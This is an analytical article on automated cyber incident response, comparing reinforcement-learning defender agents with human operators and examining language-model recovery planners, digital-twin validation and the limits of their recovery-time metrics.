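The researchers compared the two trained agents with a simple rule, which applied a defence wherever an alert indicated an attack step, and with a defender that never acted. They ran 134 sessions, about half of them with simulated employees who sent emails, opened files and used remote desktops. Five people with experience of reading logs also did the task, using the same two actions as the agents. Three faced the guided attacker and two faced the exploratory one. The table gives the average total cost, where lower is better.

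| Defender | Guided, no users | Guided, users | Exploratory, no users | Exploratory, users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 2,904 | 2,883 | 11,020 | 10,875 |
| Simple rule | 4,721 | 9,525 | 11,586 | 12,157 |
| Vejde | 6,307 | 13,205 | 12,422 | 14,270 |
| Vejde trained with noise | 3,214 | 5,812 | 7,779 | 8,597 |
| People | not tested | 2,956 | not tested | 2,875 |

Against the guided attacker, doing nothing beat every automated defender, with or without users. It also did slightly better than the human defenders on average, though one of the three beat it. Lore compromised few valuable machines on its direct path, so almost any disruption did more harm than it prevented.

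Against the exploratory attacker, the agent trained with noise had a penalty 21% to 29% lower than doing nothing, though its results varied so much between sessions that some of this advantage could be due to chance. The agent trained without noise did worse than the simple rule in all four conditions, so the benefit came from learning to treat alerts as unreliable.

When Lore was guided, simulated employees more than doubled the penalty for both the simple rule and the agent trained without noise, because the defense software reacted to alerts set off by the employees' ordinary work. The employees made less difference in the exploratory setting, where Lore's own failed attempts to reach staff computers already produced many alerts.

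People did so well because their actions caused little disruption. Against the guided attacker, that disruption averaged 815 points, compared with 4,157 for the agent trained with noise. The agent limited the attacker's damage to 1,655 points, compared with 2,141 for the people, but it caused about 3,300 points more disruption.

The ranking therefore depends on how much an organisation values keeping its machines available. Nyberg and colleagues weighted damage and disruption equally. A calculation from their averages for the guided attacker with users shows which defender has the lowest weighted total of the two at other weights.

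| How much attack damage counts, relative to disruption | Cheapest defender |
|---|---|
| Less than 1.1 times | no action |
| 1.1 to 6.9 times | people |
| 6.9 to 22 times | Vejde trained with noise |
| 22 to 85 times | simple rule |
| More than 85 times | Vejde |

If only damage mattered, the ranking would be the reverse of the ranking by disruption alone. The last two boundaries are unreliable because they depend on small differences in damage. Nyberg and colleagues estimate that attacks by the guided attacker would have to cost roughly 30% more for any agent to be worth using. Their averages support this for sessions without users, but with users, attacks would have to cost about 3.4 times as much.

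In the exploratory sessions, the two human operators had lower average damage and lower disruption than all three automated defenders, so no weighting of damage against disruption favours the agents. But there were only two operators, each in one session.

### Why simulated skill may not transfer

False alarms were more common in the range than in training. The researchers ran the network without an attacker and found a false-alert rate of 1.7% per attack step in each time step, or 3.3% with simulated employees on the network. The better agent had trained with a 1% rate and the other with no false alerts. An agent that learned to trust alerts in the simulator will therefore act too often, as will a program that treats related alerts as independent.

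The agents also missed evidence that the simulator had supplied. A technical fault stopped the translation program from recognising any attempts to connect to other parts of the network. Another mistake left Lore's entry machine without monitoring software, so the defenders could not see it or shut it down. In the simulator, a good defence could block the attacker completely.

Actions can fail in ways a simple model omits. Some shutdown commands never took effect because the monitoring software's queue was full, but the system recorded them as successful. An early version of the traffic block also cut off the blocked machine's alerts, so the agent couldn't see what happened there next. At first, the simulated employees turned machines back on after the agent had shut them down, as real employees might. The researchers removed that ability, which made the test easier for the agents.

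For several rounds, Lore was not working properly, and the researchers mistakenly credited the defenders with stopping its attacks. They noticed the problem only when they compared the agents with a defender that did nothing, which also did very well. From then on, they began each day with a session in which Lore attacked unopposed.

Training in simulation could still work despite these problems. Training with 1% noise cut the agent's cost by more than half in the guided sessions with users, so training with the rates measured in the range might reduce it further. Nyberg and colleagues also suggest continuing the training with data from the real network. But the range supplies that data slowly. A thousand two-hour sessions would take 83 days without a break and yield 240,000 steps, about an eighth of the number the agents trained on in the simulator.

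## A language model that plans for the shortest recovery

The agents trained for CAGE-2 and the Swedish cyber range needed a simulator that resembles the network they defend, which few organisations have, and could choose only from a short list of actions. Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu avoid both limits with a language model, using a method they released in August 2025 and presented at a security conference in San Diego in February 2026. The model reads a description of the network and its logs, then writes each response action as ordinary text. It predicts what each action will achieve instead of using a simulator, so the method depends on the accuracy of those predictions.

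### Recovery as six numbers

Hammar and colleagues track a response with a recovery state made of six numbers, one each for containment, assessment, preservation, eviction, hardening and restoration. Each runs from 0 (no progress) to 1 (complete). The state starts at (0,0,0,0,0,0), and turning off the wholesaler's network switch changed it to (1,0,0,0,0,0). Fractions can record partial progress, such as blocking only some of the attacker's connections, but in the instructions to the language model, each part is either true or false.

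Every action a has a cost c, which is the time it takes in the current state s. The recovery time T adds up these costs until all six parts are complete for the first time:

T = c(s₀, a₀) + c(s₁, a₁) + c(s₂, a₂) + …

If every action costs 1, T is the number of the first step at which the state is (1,1,1,1,1,1).

In a worked example, assessment and containment together take 1 minute, preserving evidence 120, eviction and hardening 25, and restoration 5, so T is 151 minutes. Preserving evidence makes up 79% of that. A team that halved the time of every other step would finish only about 10% sooner.

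An action can also combine steps that different people carry out at the same time, and it then takes as long as its longest step. Hammar and colleagues illustrate this with the WannaCry attack on Britain's National Health Service in 2017. Containment took about 8 hours, patching 5 days and full restoration about a week. The teams worked in parallel, so the recovery lasted about one week instead of two.

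The time-to-go J(s) is the expected time still needed from state s if the language model chooses all the remaining actions. It is 0 once all six parts are complete. A response action is hallucinated if it is expected to leave J unchanged:

J(s) − E[J(s′)] = 0

Here s′ is the state after the action and E is the average over the action's possible outcomes. "Hallucination" usually means a plausible but false output from a language model. This definition depends only on progress, so patching a flaw that the network does not have is a hallucinated action, even if the patch sounds sensible.

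Read strictly, the definition excludes harmful actions, because they increase J. A follow-up paper, *Hallucination-Resistant Security Planning with a Large Language Model* (Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu, 2026), closes this gap by including every action that fails to reduce the expected remaining time. Its example is shutting down a component unrelated to the incident, which causes a disruption that somebody must then repair.

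### A ransomware attack in six actions

One test incident takes place on a small network of Windows XP servers. Alerts show that one server is infected with the CryptoDefense ransomware and is contacting an outside address that the attackers control. The published answer has six actions, each completing one part of the state.

| Step | Response action | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unplug the infected server and block traffic to the attackers' address | (1,0,0,0,0,0) |
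| 2 | Search the network's traffic for other machines contacting that address | (1,1,0,0,0,0) |
| 3 | Make a complete copy of the infected server's disk | (1,1,1,0,0,0) |
| 4 | Wipe that disk and any others that are infected | (1,1,1,1,0,0) |
| 5 | Upgrade all servers from Windows XP to a supported system | (1,1,1,1,1,0) |
| 6 | Restore the data from a trusted backup, reconnect and monitor | (1,1,1,1,1,1) |

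The shortest recovery time here is 6. If a planner followed this answer, the time-to-go would fall by one at each step, from 6 to 0. If, after step 2, it patched a program the servers do not run, the state would stay at (1,1,0,0,0,0), four actions would still remain, and the recovery would take longer.

### Fine-tuning and retrieval

Hammar and colleagues started with DeepSeek-R1-14B, a language model with 14 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), compared with 671 billion in the full DeepSeek-R1. The smaller model runs on a single graphics processor, so a company can use it without sending its logs to an outside provider.

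They then fine-tuned the model, that is, trained it further on examples of the task. They made the first 500 examples by attacking a virtual test network of 64 hosts and pairing the resulting alerts with suitable responses. Two larger models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, used these to write similar examples for other attacks and systems, bringing the total to 68,000. More than 99% of the examples are therefore synthetic, although Help Net Security's *Using lightweight LLMs to cut incident response times and reduce hallucinations* calls them "historical incidents".

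The examples train the model to write the next action and to predict which of the six parts are complete. On 500 examples kept out of training, fine-tuning raised the share of actions that matched the correct answer from 16% to 89%. But even before fine-tuning, the model nearly always chose the right type of action, such as containment. Its F1 score for choosing the type, which combines precision and recall, rose only from 0.93 to 0.97. Hammar and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mainly taught the model to write actions in the style of the training data. The 500 test examples came from the same mostly synthetic collection as the training data, so the 89% is weak evidence of how the model would perform in real incidents.

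The second part of the method, retrieval, supplies information missing from the training data. A program searches the logs for indicators of compromise, such as internet addresses and the catalogue numbers of known software flaws, looks them up in a public exchange of threat reports, and adds the results to the logs. Hammar and colleagues give the example of a flaw discovered in 2021 and a model trained on data up to 2020. The model suggests only isolating the machine without retrieval, but suggests specific fixes for the flaw with it.

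### Three candidates and nine simulated recoveries

The third part is lookahead planning. At each step, the language model writes three candidate actions (N = 3). For each candidate, it predicts the resulting state, then keeps writing next actions and predicting their results until it predicts that all six parts of the recovery are complete. It does this three times per candidate (M = 3) and averages the lengths of the simulated recoveries. The planner selects the candidate with the shortest average.

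Suppose the averages are 4, 3 and 3. The candidate with 4 is probably hallucinated, because it seems to use up a step without making progress. The planner therefore chooses one of the other two.

This requires a lot of computation. If each simulated recovery lasts six actions, it takes 11 calls to the model, six to predict the state and five to generate new actions. Nine simulations then take 99 calls for the first decision alone. Planning time grows in proportion to the number of candidates when the simulations run one after another, but hardly grows when they run in parallel on several processors.

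### How accurate the predictions must be

Hammar and colleagues prove that the planner will always select a useful action over a hallucinated one if at least one candidate is useful, there are enough simulations to average out chance, and

δ > 2η‖J‖(‖J̃‖ + 1)

δ is the smallest reduction in time-to-go from any useful action. ‖J‖ is the longest expected time-to-go from any state, and ‖J̃‖ is the longest that the language model predicts. The model's prediction error for an action in a given state is the sum of the differences between the predicted and true probabilities of each possible next state, and η is the largest such error over all actions and states.

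Suppose that a useful action always saves one step (δ = 1) and that both longest times are 6. The right-hand side is then 2 × 6 × 7 = 84 times η, so η must be below 1/84, or about 0.012. If wiping a disk always evicts the attacker, for example, the model must predict success with a probability of at least 99.4%, because the errors on success and failure, 0.006 each, add up to 0.012. The model would have to be this accurate about every action in every state.

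The actual requirement is probably stricter. J applies to a model that chooses its actions without lookahead, and in the tests, plans made that way averaged a recovery time of 20.87, including a penalty for unnecessary steps. If both longest times are 20.87, η must be below about 0.001.

Hammar and colleagues describe how to estimate δ and η from past incidents but do not publish estimates. No language model seems likely to meet the condition for every action that can be put into words. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the planner can still choose well when the model does not meet it. The proof is more useful as a guide to when lookahead should work best, which is when recoveries are short, each useful action achieves a lot, and the model predicts outcomes accurately.

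Running more simulations per candidate also makes the planner less likely to choose a useless action. Suppose the first three parts of the ransomware response are complete, and the planner compares wiping the disk with patching a program that the servers do not run. A simulated recovery takes three actions if the model predicts that the candidate completed a part, and four if not. Say the model gives the wipe an 80% chance of completing eviction and the patch a 30% chance of completing hardening. With three simulations per candidate and ties decided at random, the planner picks the useless patch about one time in ten. With ten simulations, it does so less than one time in a hundred.

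But if the model wrongly gives the patch a 90% chance, extra simulations make the planner choose it more reliably. They reduce random error but don't correct mistaken predictions, and here the same model writes the candidates and predicts their effects. The later planner by Gao and colleagues also compares its predictions with what happens.

### Thirty samples and the chance that every candidate is useless

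Lookahead can't help if all the candidates are hallucinated. If each of the N candidates is hallucinated with probability h, independently of the others, the chance that all of them are is hᴺ. Hammar and colleagues estimate h by checking a sample of L actions. They prove that the true rate exceeds the measured rate by ε or more with probability at most e^(−2ε²L).

With 30 samples and 99% confidence, the margin ε is about 0.28. If 6 of the 30 actions were hallucinated, the measured rate would be 20%, but the true rate could be as high as 48%. The chance that all three candidates are useless would then be up to 11%, compared with 0.8% if the true rate were 20%. Reducing the margin to 5 percentage points would require checking about 920 actions.

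In the tests, the measured hallucination rate stayed below this theoretical limit. It fell roughly linearly as the number of candidates rose from one to four, whereas hᴺ shrinks by a constant factor with each extra candidate. One reason is that three simulations are too few to pick out the useful candidate every time. The measured rate was lower with ten simulations per candidate.

Another likely reason is that some incidents are harder than others. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, studied language models that made repeated attempts at 128 maths problems. On any single problem, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts. The average of this chance over all problems falls much more slowly, because it comes to depend mostly on a few problems that the model almost never solves.

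The same could happen with response actions. Suppose the hallucination rate is 5% in four out of five incidents and 80% in the fifth, so the average is 20%. The table compares how often all the candidates are hallucinated in this case and when every incident has a rate of 20%.

| Candidates | Every incident at 20% | Mixed incidents | Limit if the true rate is at most 48% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 48% |
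| 2 | 4% | 13% | 23% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10% | 11% |
| 4 | 0.2% | 8% | 5% |

Extra candidates help least with the hard incidents, which account for nearly all the remaining failures. With four candidates, the mixed incidents exceed the theoretical limit, which assumes a single rate for all of them. This did not happen in the tests, so the test incidents may have differed less from one another than the incidents in this example.

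### Results against large models from 2025

Hammar and colleagues tested the planner on 25 incidents from four public datasets and on 5 false alarms, each with logs and a short description of the network. The datasets contain no response plans, so the researchers wrote the correct answers by hand, according to their follow-up. They compared the planner with three much larger models and repeated every test five times.

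| Model | Recovery time | Ineffective actions | Failed recoveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner (14 billion parameters) | 13.46 | 8.4% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.21 | 11.1% | 3.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 17.09 | 12.0% | 4.5% |
| OpenAI o3 | 17.28 | 12.3% | 4.2% |

The planner's average recovery time was 17% shorter than that of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the large models, and 22% shorter than that of o3. Help Net Security mistakenly gives 22% as the lead over the best large model. The gap between the planner and Gemini in failed recoveries, where the plan did not restore the system, was smaller than the variation between repeated tests. The three large models date from 2025 and their makers have since released much stronger ones, so the results do not show how the planner would compare with current models.

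The lead also varied greatly between datasets, as the results in the conference slides by Hammar and colleagues show.

| Dataset | Planner | Best large model |
|---|---|---|
| CTU-Malware-2014 | 14.22 | 14.39 (DeepSeek-R1) |
| CIC-IDS-2017 | 12.78 | 12.71 (o3) |
| AIT-IDS-V2-2022 | 14.41 | 15.53 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| CSLE-IDS-2024 | 12.41 | 16.71 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |

The planner roughly tied with the best large model on two datasets and was 7% faster on a third. Its biggest lead, 26%, was on CSLE-IDS-2024, which Hammar created with Stadler. The attacks listed for that dataset include SambaCry, Shellshock and an exploit of a 2015 flaw. Hammar and colleagues used all three attacks to produce the original 500 training examples, so the planner's lead there may come partly from having seen similar attacks in training.

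The column for ineffective actions is hard to interpret. For all 16 combinations of model and dataset, the recovery time is 4.9 to 5.2 higher than the percentage of ineffective actions, and there is no obvious reason for a percentage to follow a count of steps so closely. The column may instead contain the average number of ineffective actions per incident. The planner's typical plan would then have about five useful actions and eight ineffective ones, so an operator would have to discard most of its suggestions. If the figures are percentages, only about one action in twelve was ineffective, but the plans contained about twice as many useful actions as the ransomware example needed.

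### What each part contributed

The researchers also removed one part of the method at a time.

| Version | Recovery time | Failed recoveries |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 13.46 | 3.0% |
| Without retrieval | 14.68 | 4.1% |
| Without lookahead | 20.87 | 7.8% |
| Without fine-tuning | 25.68 | 12.6% |

Without lookahead, the small model did worse than all three large ones. The comparison is between a small model with lookahead and large models that answered directly. Lookahead might have helped the large models just as much, but the published tests do not include large models with lookahead.

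Fine-tuning made the biggest difference, but the size of its effect depends on how the plans are scored. The tests compare each plan with a correct answer that the researchers wrote, so a model trained on their style could score higher just by phrasing and dividing its actions as they do. The large models had no such training, though two of them had written most of the training examples.

Retrieval had the smallest effect, perhaps because the test incidents used well-known attacks, such as those exploiting Heartbleed, a software flaw disclosed in 2014. The model had probably learned about these attacks in training. Retrieval should matter more when the attacker uses a flaw disclosed only a week earlier.

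### Comparison with reinforcement learning

Hammar and colleagues also compared the planner with PPO, the reinforcement-learning method behind several CAGE-2 agents. They used two simulated incidents, one from CAGE-2 and one from Hammar and Stadler's earlier work on intrusion prevention. After 10 to 20 minutes of training on each incident, PPO had recovery times and failure rates similar to the planner's. The planner needed no training on the incidents, and it took fewer ineffective actions than PPO on the one from CAGE-2.

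This is an advantage for the planner when an attack is new, since responders can hardly wait for somebody to build a simulator of their network and train an agent in it. But these results can't be compared with the CAGE-2 scores in earlier papers, because the researchers measured recovery time instead of points and removed the decoys, which prevent attacks instead of responding to them. General-purpose PPO is also a weak baseline on CAGE-2, where it came far behind the best methods in the 2025 comparison.

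### Counting actions as time

The 151-minute example measures time, but the test results count actions, each as 1, or as 2 if it includes unnecessary steps. In the follow-up, Hammar and colleagues state that T measures the number of actions, not elapsed time. An improvement from 16.21 to 13.46 therefore means fewer or better-chosen actions, and does not show that a company would reopen 17% sooner.

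The ransomware example shows how much T can differ from the actual recovery time. Suppose unplugging the server takes 5 minutes, searching the traffic 1 hour, copying the disk 3 hours, wiping it half an hour, upgrading all the servers 3 days and restoring the data 1 day. The total is about 100 hours, and the upgrade accounts for 72% of it. If the responders could safely protect the old servers in an hour instead of upgrading them, they would finish almost three days sooner, but T would still be 6. One unnecessary five-minute scan would raise T from 6 to 8 but lengthen the actual recovery by less than 0.1%.

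T also depends on how the model divides its text into actions. The first step of the published answer unplugs the server and changes the firewall, but counts as one action. A model that wrote these as two actions would get a worse score for the same work. The wholesaler's nine-day recovery could also be written as six actions, so it would score the same as a six-action recovery that took an afternoon.

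Hammar and colleagues chose this measure because the duration of an action varies between organisations, and they want to test decision quality separately from the speed of disks and technicians. The method can also work with minutes if an organisation provides estimates of how long actions take, based on past incidents or exercises. With realistic estimates the planner might choose differently, for example by avoiding a three-day upgrade, but the published tests do not show whether it would.

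### What the shortest recovery leaves out

Even if T were measured in minutes, it would miss some of the damage, because none of the six parts measures how much of the business keeps running during the response. Suppose the wholesaler's planner can either turn off the whole network in one action, or use an extra action to find the two infected computers and isolate only those. The first plan is shorter but stops work for all forty employees, while the second stops it for only a few. The model's instructions tell it to minimise unnecessary disruption, but the planner compares candidates by recovery time alone. Hammar and colleagues note that an organisation could add the cost of disruption to the sum. Doing so would require the same kind of estimates as choosing Jaguar Land Rover's restart order.

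Evidence is one of the six parts, so a planner cannot skip it. But preservation takes 120 minutes in the 151-minute example, so shortening it could save the most time. If the model accepted a ten-minute copy of the logs as sufficient, T would fall to 41 minutes, a 73% reduction. A prosecutor might later need the full disk images, but the planner cannot count their absence as a loss, because it treats preservation as complete once the model predicts that it is.

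The published algorithm also relies on predictions to decide when the other parts are complete. It reads the logs once, at the start, and then updates the state from the model's predictions. If the model predicts that the attacker has gone, the plan moves on, even if the attacker has a second stolen password. An operator can supply new logs and start again, but the algorithm does not require this.

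The recovery time T is counted only until all six parts are first complete, so a later reinfection does not count against the plan. Suppose a six-action plan has a 25% chance of letting the attacker back in, a seven-action plan has a 5% chance, and each reinfection means repeating the whole plan. The expected totals are then 6 ÷ 0.75 = 8 actions for the six-action plan and 7 ÷ 0.95 = 7.4 for the seven-action plan. A planner that minimises T chooses the six-action plan, even though it takes more actions on average. The hardening part is meant to prevent reinfection, but only by the same attack, and only if the model correctly judges that the hardening is sufficient.

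### People still check the plan

Hammar and colleagues present the method as a decision-support tool and say that people need to oversee critical decisions. Hammar told Help Net Security that operators should check suggestions against the available evidence. He considers fully autonomous incident response unrealistic in the next few years, because networks, attacks and regulations differ so much.

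The number of actions in a plan is a better measure of how long an operator spends checking it than of recovery time. Suppose an operator needs five minutes to check each action. A plan of 13 actions takes 65 minutes to check and one of 16 takes 80, so the shorter plan saves 15 minutes of skilled work. Checking the whole plan before starting would be too slow against ransomware, so the operator could approve the first containment action immediately and check later actions while earlier ones run.

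The plans are also short enough to read during an incident. They typically fill two or three pages, while a conventional playbook often has more than forty, many of them on general principles. Hammar gives the example of an operator who is called at 2 a.m. and would otherwise have to trace the attack through several monitoring systems. He expects less benefit when speed is not critical, and only initial help with very new or sophisticated attacks that need deep expert analysis.

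The researchers have not yet tested the method with operators in a working SOC. They chose public datasets because SOC data is sensitive and other researchers could not repeat experiments that used it. The results therefore don't show how often a tired operator would notice that a plausible action was useless.

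## Planners that test their guesses, and the minutes they leave out

The planner that Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu built reads the logs once and then relies on its own predictions of what each action achieves. Yiran Gao and Tao Li of City University of Hong Kong, working with different colleagues, published three planners in 2026 that check such predictions. The first compares the alerts it predicts with the alerts that arrive. The other two test commands in a digital twin, an isolated replica of the affected network. Most of the recovery times the researchers report exclude the time spent checking.

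### Comparing expected alerts with real ones

Gao and colleagues released *In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response* in February. Their planner uses a language model the same size as the earlier planner's. It first guesses the attacker's tactics from ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attack methods, then chooses each action by the same kind of lookahead as before.

In a new step, the model also predicts the next alerts, each with a type (such as a detected trojan) and a priority. If the real alerts clearly differ from the predicted ones, the planner sends both to GPT-5.2, a larger OpenAI model, which proposes a better guess about the tactics. The planner then continues from that guess.

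Suppose the wholesaler's planner guesses that the attacker only wants to steal files. It blocks the file server's outgoing traffic and expects little more than the usual alerts, but then alerts arrive about failed logins on the account server. Theft does not explain those, so the planner now guesses that the attacker is spreading and protects the account server next. Comparing expected alerts with actual ones helps only if the possible attacks cause different alerts, and file theft and ransomware may look the same until encryption starts.

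On test data, the model predicted alerts fairly well for four common combinations of tactics, with F1 scores between 0.74 and 0.88. For normal activity, the most common category, the score was only 0.57. Gao and colleagues explain that alerts on a healthy network are false alarms, which follow no pattern.

This weakness could cause trouble just after containment succeeds, because the attacker's alerts stop and mostly false alarms remain. The model's predictions then get worse even though its guess about the attacker was right. The planner also requires a minimum share of the predicted alerts, for example 60%, to appear in the log before it plans several steps ahead. A model that scores 0.57 on a quiet network will often fall below that threshold, and the planner may then revise a correct guess.

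The planner's recovery time was up to 23% shorter than that of three large models from 2025, the same three used for comparison with the earlier planner. Recovery time is again measured in actions instead of minutes. Each superfluous action, as judged by GPT-5.2, adds 1 extra unit, and a plan that fails to restore the system counts as 20. A five-action plan with two superfluous actions would count as 7 units, and if one in ten such plans failed, the average would rise to 8.3. GPT-5.2 also helps the planner during the response, so its scoring may be biased towards plans that follow from its own guesses.

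Removing the revision of guesses lowered performance only slightly, while removing fine-tuning or lookahead lowered it much more. Gao and colleagues suspect that the test plans, typically five actions long, were too short for revision to matter. The recorded logs may be another reason, because they don't change in response to the planner's actions and so contain few of the surprises that revision should handle.

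### Stages that never reopen

Under the instructions for the February planner's model, a recovery stage can change from incomplete to complete but never back. Once the model records that it has evicted the attacker, eviction stays marked complete.

Suppose the wholesaler's team resets the bookkeeper's password, and the attacker returns at noon with the administrator's. New alerts could change the planner's guess about the attacker's tactics, but they could not reopen containment or eviction. The planner would go on to hardening and restoration, and might reconnect machines while the attacker was still in the network. Not reopening finished stages makes planning easier, because every simulated recovery moves forward and eventually ends. But it leaves out the case that worried Jaguar Land Rover's security chief, a follow-on attack after the restart.

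### Which machine to recover first

The February planner records one set of six stages for the whole incident. In *Agentic Incident Response through Digital Twin-Enhanced Multiscale Planning*, Gao, Li and Hammar (2026) gave each machine its own six stages, so their planner must also choose which machine to recover first. They released it in August and tested it on a network of five servers.

The planner bases the order on an attack graph, in which each point is a machine and each arrow is a possible attack step with a probability. To build the graph, the model reads the incident description ten times and keeps the tactics it identifies in more than half of those readings. The planner then repeatedly tries the matching techniques along each connection in the digital twin. If they work in eight of ten attempts, the arrow gets a probability of 80%.

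The cost of recovering one machine consists of the time this takes, t, and a penalty for the machines that wait:

cost = t + λ × t × (sum of importance × position in the queue, over the waiting machines)

The machines' importance weights add up to 1, and λ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how heavily delay counts. Suppose three of the wholesaler's machines are compromised. The account server has a weight of 0.6, the file server 0.3 and the bookkeeper's computer 0.1. Each takes ten minutes to recover, and λ is 0.5.

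| Order of recovery | Weighted queue | Cost of the first step in minutes |
|---|---|---|
| account server, file server, computer | 0.3 × 2 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.9 | 14.5 |
| file server, account server, computer | 0.6 × 2 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.5 | 17.5 |
| computer, account server, file server | 0.6 × 2 + 0.3 × 3 = 2.1 | 20.5 |
| computer, file server, account server | 0.3 × 2 + 0.6 × 3 = 2.4 | 22 |

The planner simulates several steps ahead for each order it tries, letting the attack spread along the arrows, and picks the order with the best result. Five servers can be ordered in 120 ways, but the number grows so fast with network size that the planner only tries variations on its previous order.

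The planner uses the same average duration for every machine when it compares repair orders, so it ignores differences in repair time and can choose a worse order. If the account server took an hour to fix and the bookkeeper's computer took five minutes, it could be better to fix the computer first. The server would then wait only five extra minutes, whereas the computer would wait an hour if the server went first.

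Errors in the attack graph could do more harm. The model recognises some tactics very well, with an F1 score of 0.96 for running malicious code, but it scores 0.66 for moving between machines and 0.46 for gaining higher privileges. When it identifies an attacker gaining higher privileges, it is wrong 62% of the time. Moving between machines and gaining privileges largely determine how an attack spreads, so the order depends most on the least accurate parts of the graph.

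Ten readings remove some random errors but can also discard correct guesses. If the attacker used a tactic that the model names in 40% of its readings, the planner drops it 83% of the time, assuming the readings are independent. Gao and colleagues list wrong guesses about tactics as a limitation, because they make the graph inaccurate and the order less useful.

### Testing commands in a replica

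After choosing a machine, the planner prompts the model for recovery actions and tests them in the twin. It rules out any command that fails there by giving it an infinite penalty. It times the others and favors the fastest route through the remaining stages.

In a separate test, Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, compared 150 of the model's actions with reference answers and judged that 85% advanced the recovery as far as the reference answers did. If a machine needs six actions and each works 85% of the time, all six work at the first attempt about 38% of the time. Testing lets the planner discard bad actions before committing to them.

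The researchers ran each method 50 times on each of three attacks, which compromised three, four and five servers. The planner fully recovered the network in around 90% of runs. Four large models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, each did so in less than 75% of runs. The planner's commands took 15.1% less time to run than theirs.

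The comparison also included Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu's planner, which has no twin. It and another published agent, IRCopilot, recovered the network in only 50% to 65% of runs. Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu's planner had failed in 3% of incidents in its original tests, but those tests used different incidents and compared written actions with written answers. Here the commands had to work on running servers.

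The 90% is probably too high for a real company, because the planner tests its commands in the same twin used to judge whether the recovery succeeded. A company's twin would differ from its live network in unnoticed ways. *CSLE* (Hammar, 2026) describes a platform for building such twins from software containers, which copy programs, settings and network delays. Strategies learned in simulation did slightly worse in the twin, and for safety reasons Hammar has not tried them on a live network.

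Testing is also slow. Hammar reports that a single attack or reconfiguration in a twin can take several minutes, compared with milliseconds in a simulation. Hammar and colleagues therefore proposed, in their follow-up from February, to test only when the model seems unsure. The model writes three candidate actions and predicts how many steps would remain after each. The planner measures their agreement as

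agreement = e^(−0.9 × variance of the three predictions)

and asks for feedback, from a twin or an expert, if the result is 0.9 or less. For predictions of 4, 4 and 5 steps, the variance is 0.22 and the agreement 0.82, so even a one-step difference triggers a check. The researchers set the limit using 100 examples of useless actions so that at most 5% of such actions would pass unchecked.

The planner asked for feedback 2.24 times on average, and 1.13 of those requests were unnecessary. In the tests, the feedback was a written explanation of why an action would or would not work, so nobody measured how long the checks would take in a real digital twin. The method also misses shared mistakes, because the predictions of all three candidates may agree perfectly if they rest on the same false belief.

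### Replaying the attack

A twin can test both commands and guesses about the attacker. In *Hierarchical Agentic Incident Response with Digital-Twin-Validated Attack Inference*, also from August, Gao, Chen and Li (2026) built a replica with about 33 machines and other components. One fine-tuned model reconstructs the attack from the alerts as a list of steps, each with its target. The planner carries out those steps in the twin and compares the effects, such as the affected machines, the attacker's privileges, the alerts and any backdoors, with those of the real incident. If they differ, the model can revise its reconstruction once.

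This was tested on three attacks, and the model made 20 attempts at each. The table gives the average share of the real attack steps that the model named, calculated from the published rates for each step.

| Attack | Before the replay | After the replay |
|---|---|---|
| Novice, five steps | 50% | 60% |
| Experienced, five steps | 76% | 87% |
| Expert, four steps | 100% | 100% |

The biggest gain was for a 2010 flaw that gives an intruder higher privileges. The model named it in 15% of attempts before the replay and 65% after. When the attacker lacks those privileges in a replay, it is probably clear that a step is missing.

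The "novice" attack was the hardest to reconstruct, perhaps because three of its five steps involve guessing passwords, which may look like employees mistyping theirs. Every step of the expert attack exploits a software flaw, and such attacks tend to leave distinctive alerts. If this explains the difference, the method is weakest against intruders who log in with stolen passwords. That would matter because most intrusions involve no malware, according to CrowdStrike's figures.

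A replay can match the incident even if the reconstruction is wrong, because two different attacks can leave the same traces. The twin must also contain whatever the attacker used. If the wholesaler's twin lacked the file with the administrator's password, no replay could show how the attacker reached the account server.

A wrong model of the attacker does not always lead to a bad decision. Hammar proved that if the simulator's probabilities are off by at most α (the sum of the errors over all outcomes), the predicted score is off by at most

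αγβ / (1 − γ)²

Here β is the largest reward or penalty in one step and γ is the weight of each step relative to the one before. With γ = 0.99 and α = 0.01, the limit is 99β, which is almost useless because no score can exceed 100β. In his experiment, he gave a simulator wrong values for the attacker's chance of success. Its predicted scores shifted noticeably, but the strategies that programs learned in it performed almost as well in the twin. He changed only one number, though. Leaving the arrow to the account server out of the graph would be a worse mistake, because the planner would not consider that route at all.

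The 33-component planner also simplifies how it orders the machines. Each minute spent on one machine adds one minute of waiting for every machine still in the queue, however important it is. If three machines take 5, 20 and 60 minutes, recovering them from shortest to longest gives 30 minutes of waiting in total, and the reverse order gives 140. If the planner has the same estimate for all three, every order gives the same total, so the account server gets no priority. In this model, a safe machine also stays safe, so the attack cannot spread during the recovery.

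The planner succeeded in 90%, 88% and 86% of trials on the three attacks, compared with 72%, 67% and 60% for the best large model on each. Its success rate was highest on the attack it reconstructed worst. Either recovery does not require a full reconstruction of the attack, or the test did not penalise the planner for steps it overlooked. The definition of success requires every recovery stage to be complete and the commands to pass in the twin, but does not mention overlooked steps.

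### An end-to-end clock

The five-server results leave out the time spent planning, running the language model and testing in the twin. If running the commands takes two minutes, a 15.1% saving is about 20 seconds. Gao and colleagues also published the planning time for the 33-component planner. The table compares that planner with GPT-5.5, which planned fastest of the large models.

| Attack | Planning, their planner | Running commands, their planner | Planning, GPT-5.5 | Running commands, GPT-5.5 |
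|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 79.8 min | 43.5 s | 28.5 min | 66.7 s |
| Experienced | 102.9 min | 137.9 s | 71.4 min | 142.8 s |
| Expert | 106.7 min | 144.4 s | 77.2 min | 148.6 s |

Planning takes about 98% to 99% of the planner's total time. On the novice attack, the planner spent 23 fewer seconds running commands but 51 more minutes planning them.

Still, its plans fail less often. If a failed attempt takes as long as a successful one, and responders keep trying with the same chance of success, the average time to a working recovery is the total time for one attempt divided by the success rate.

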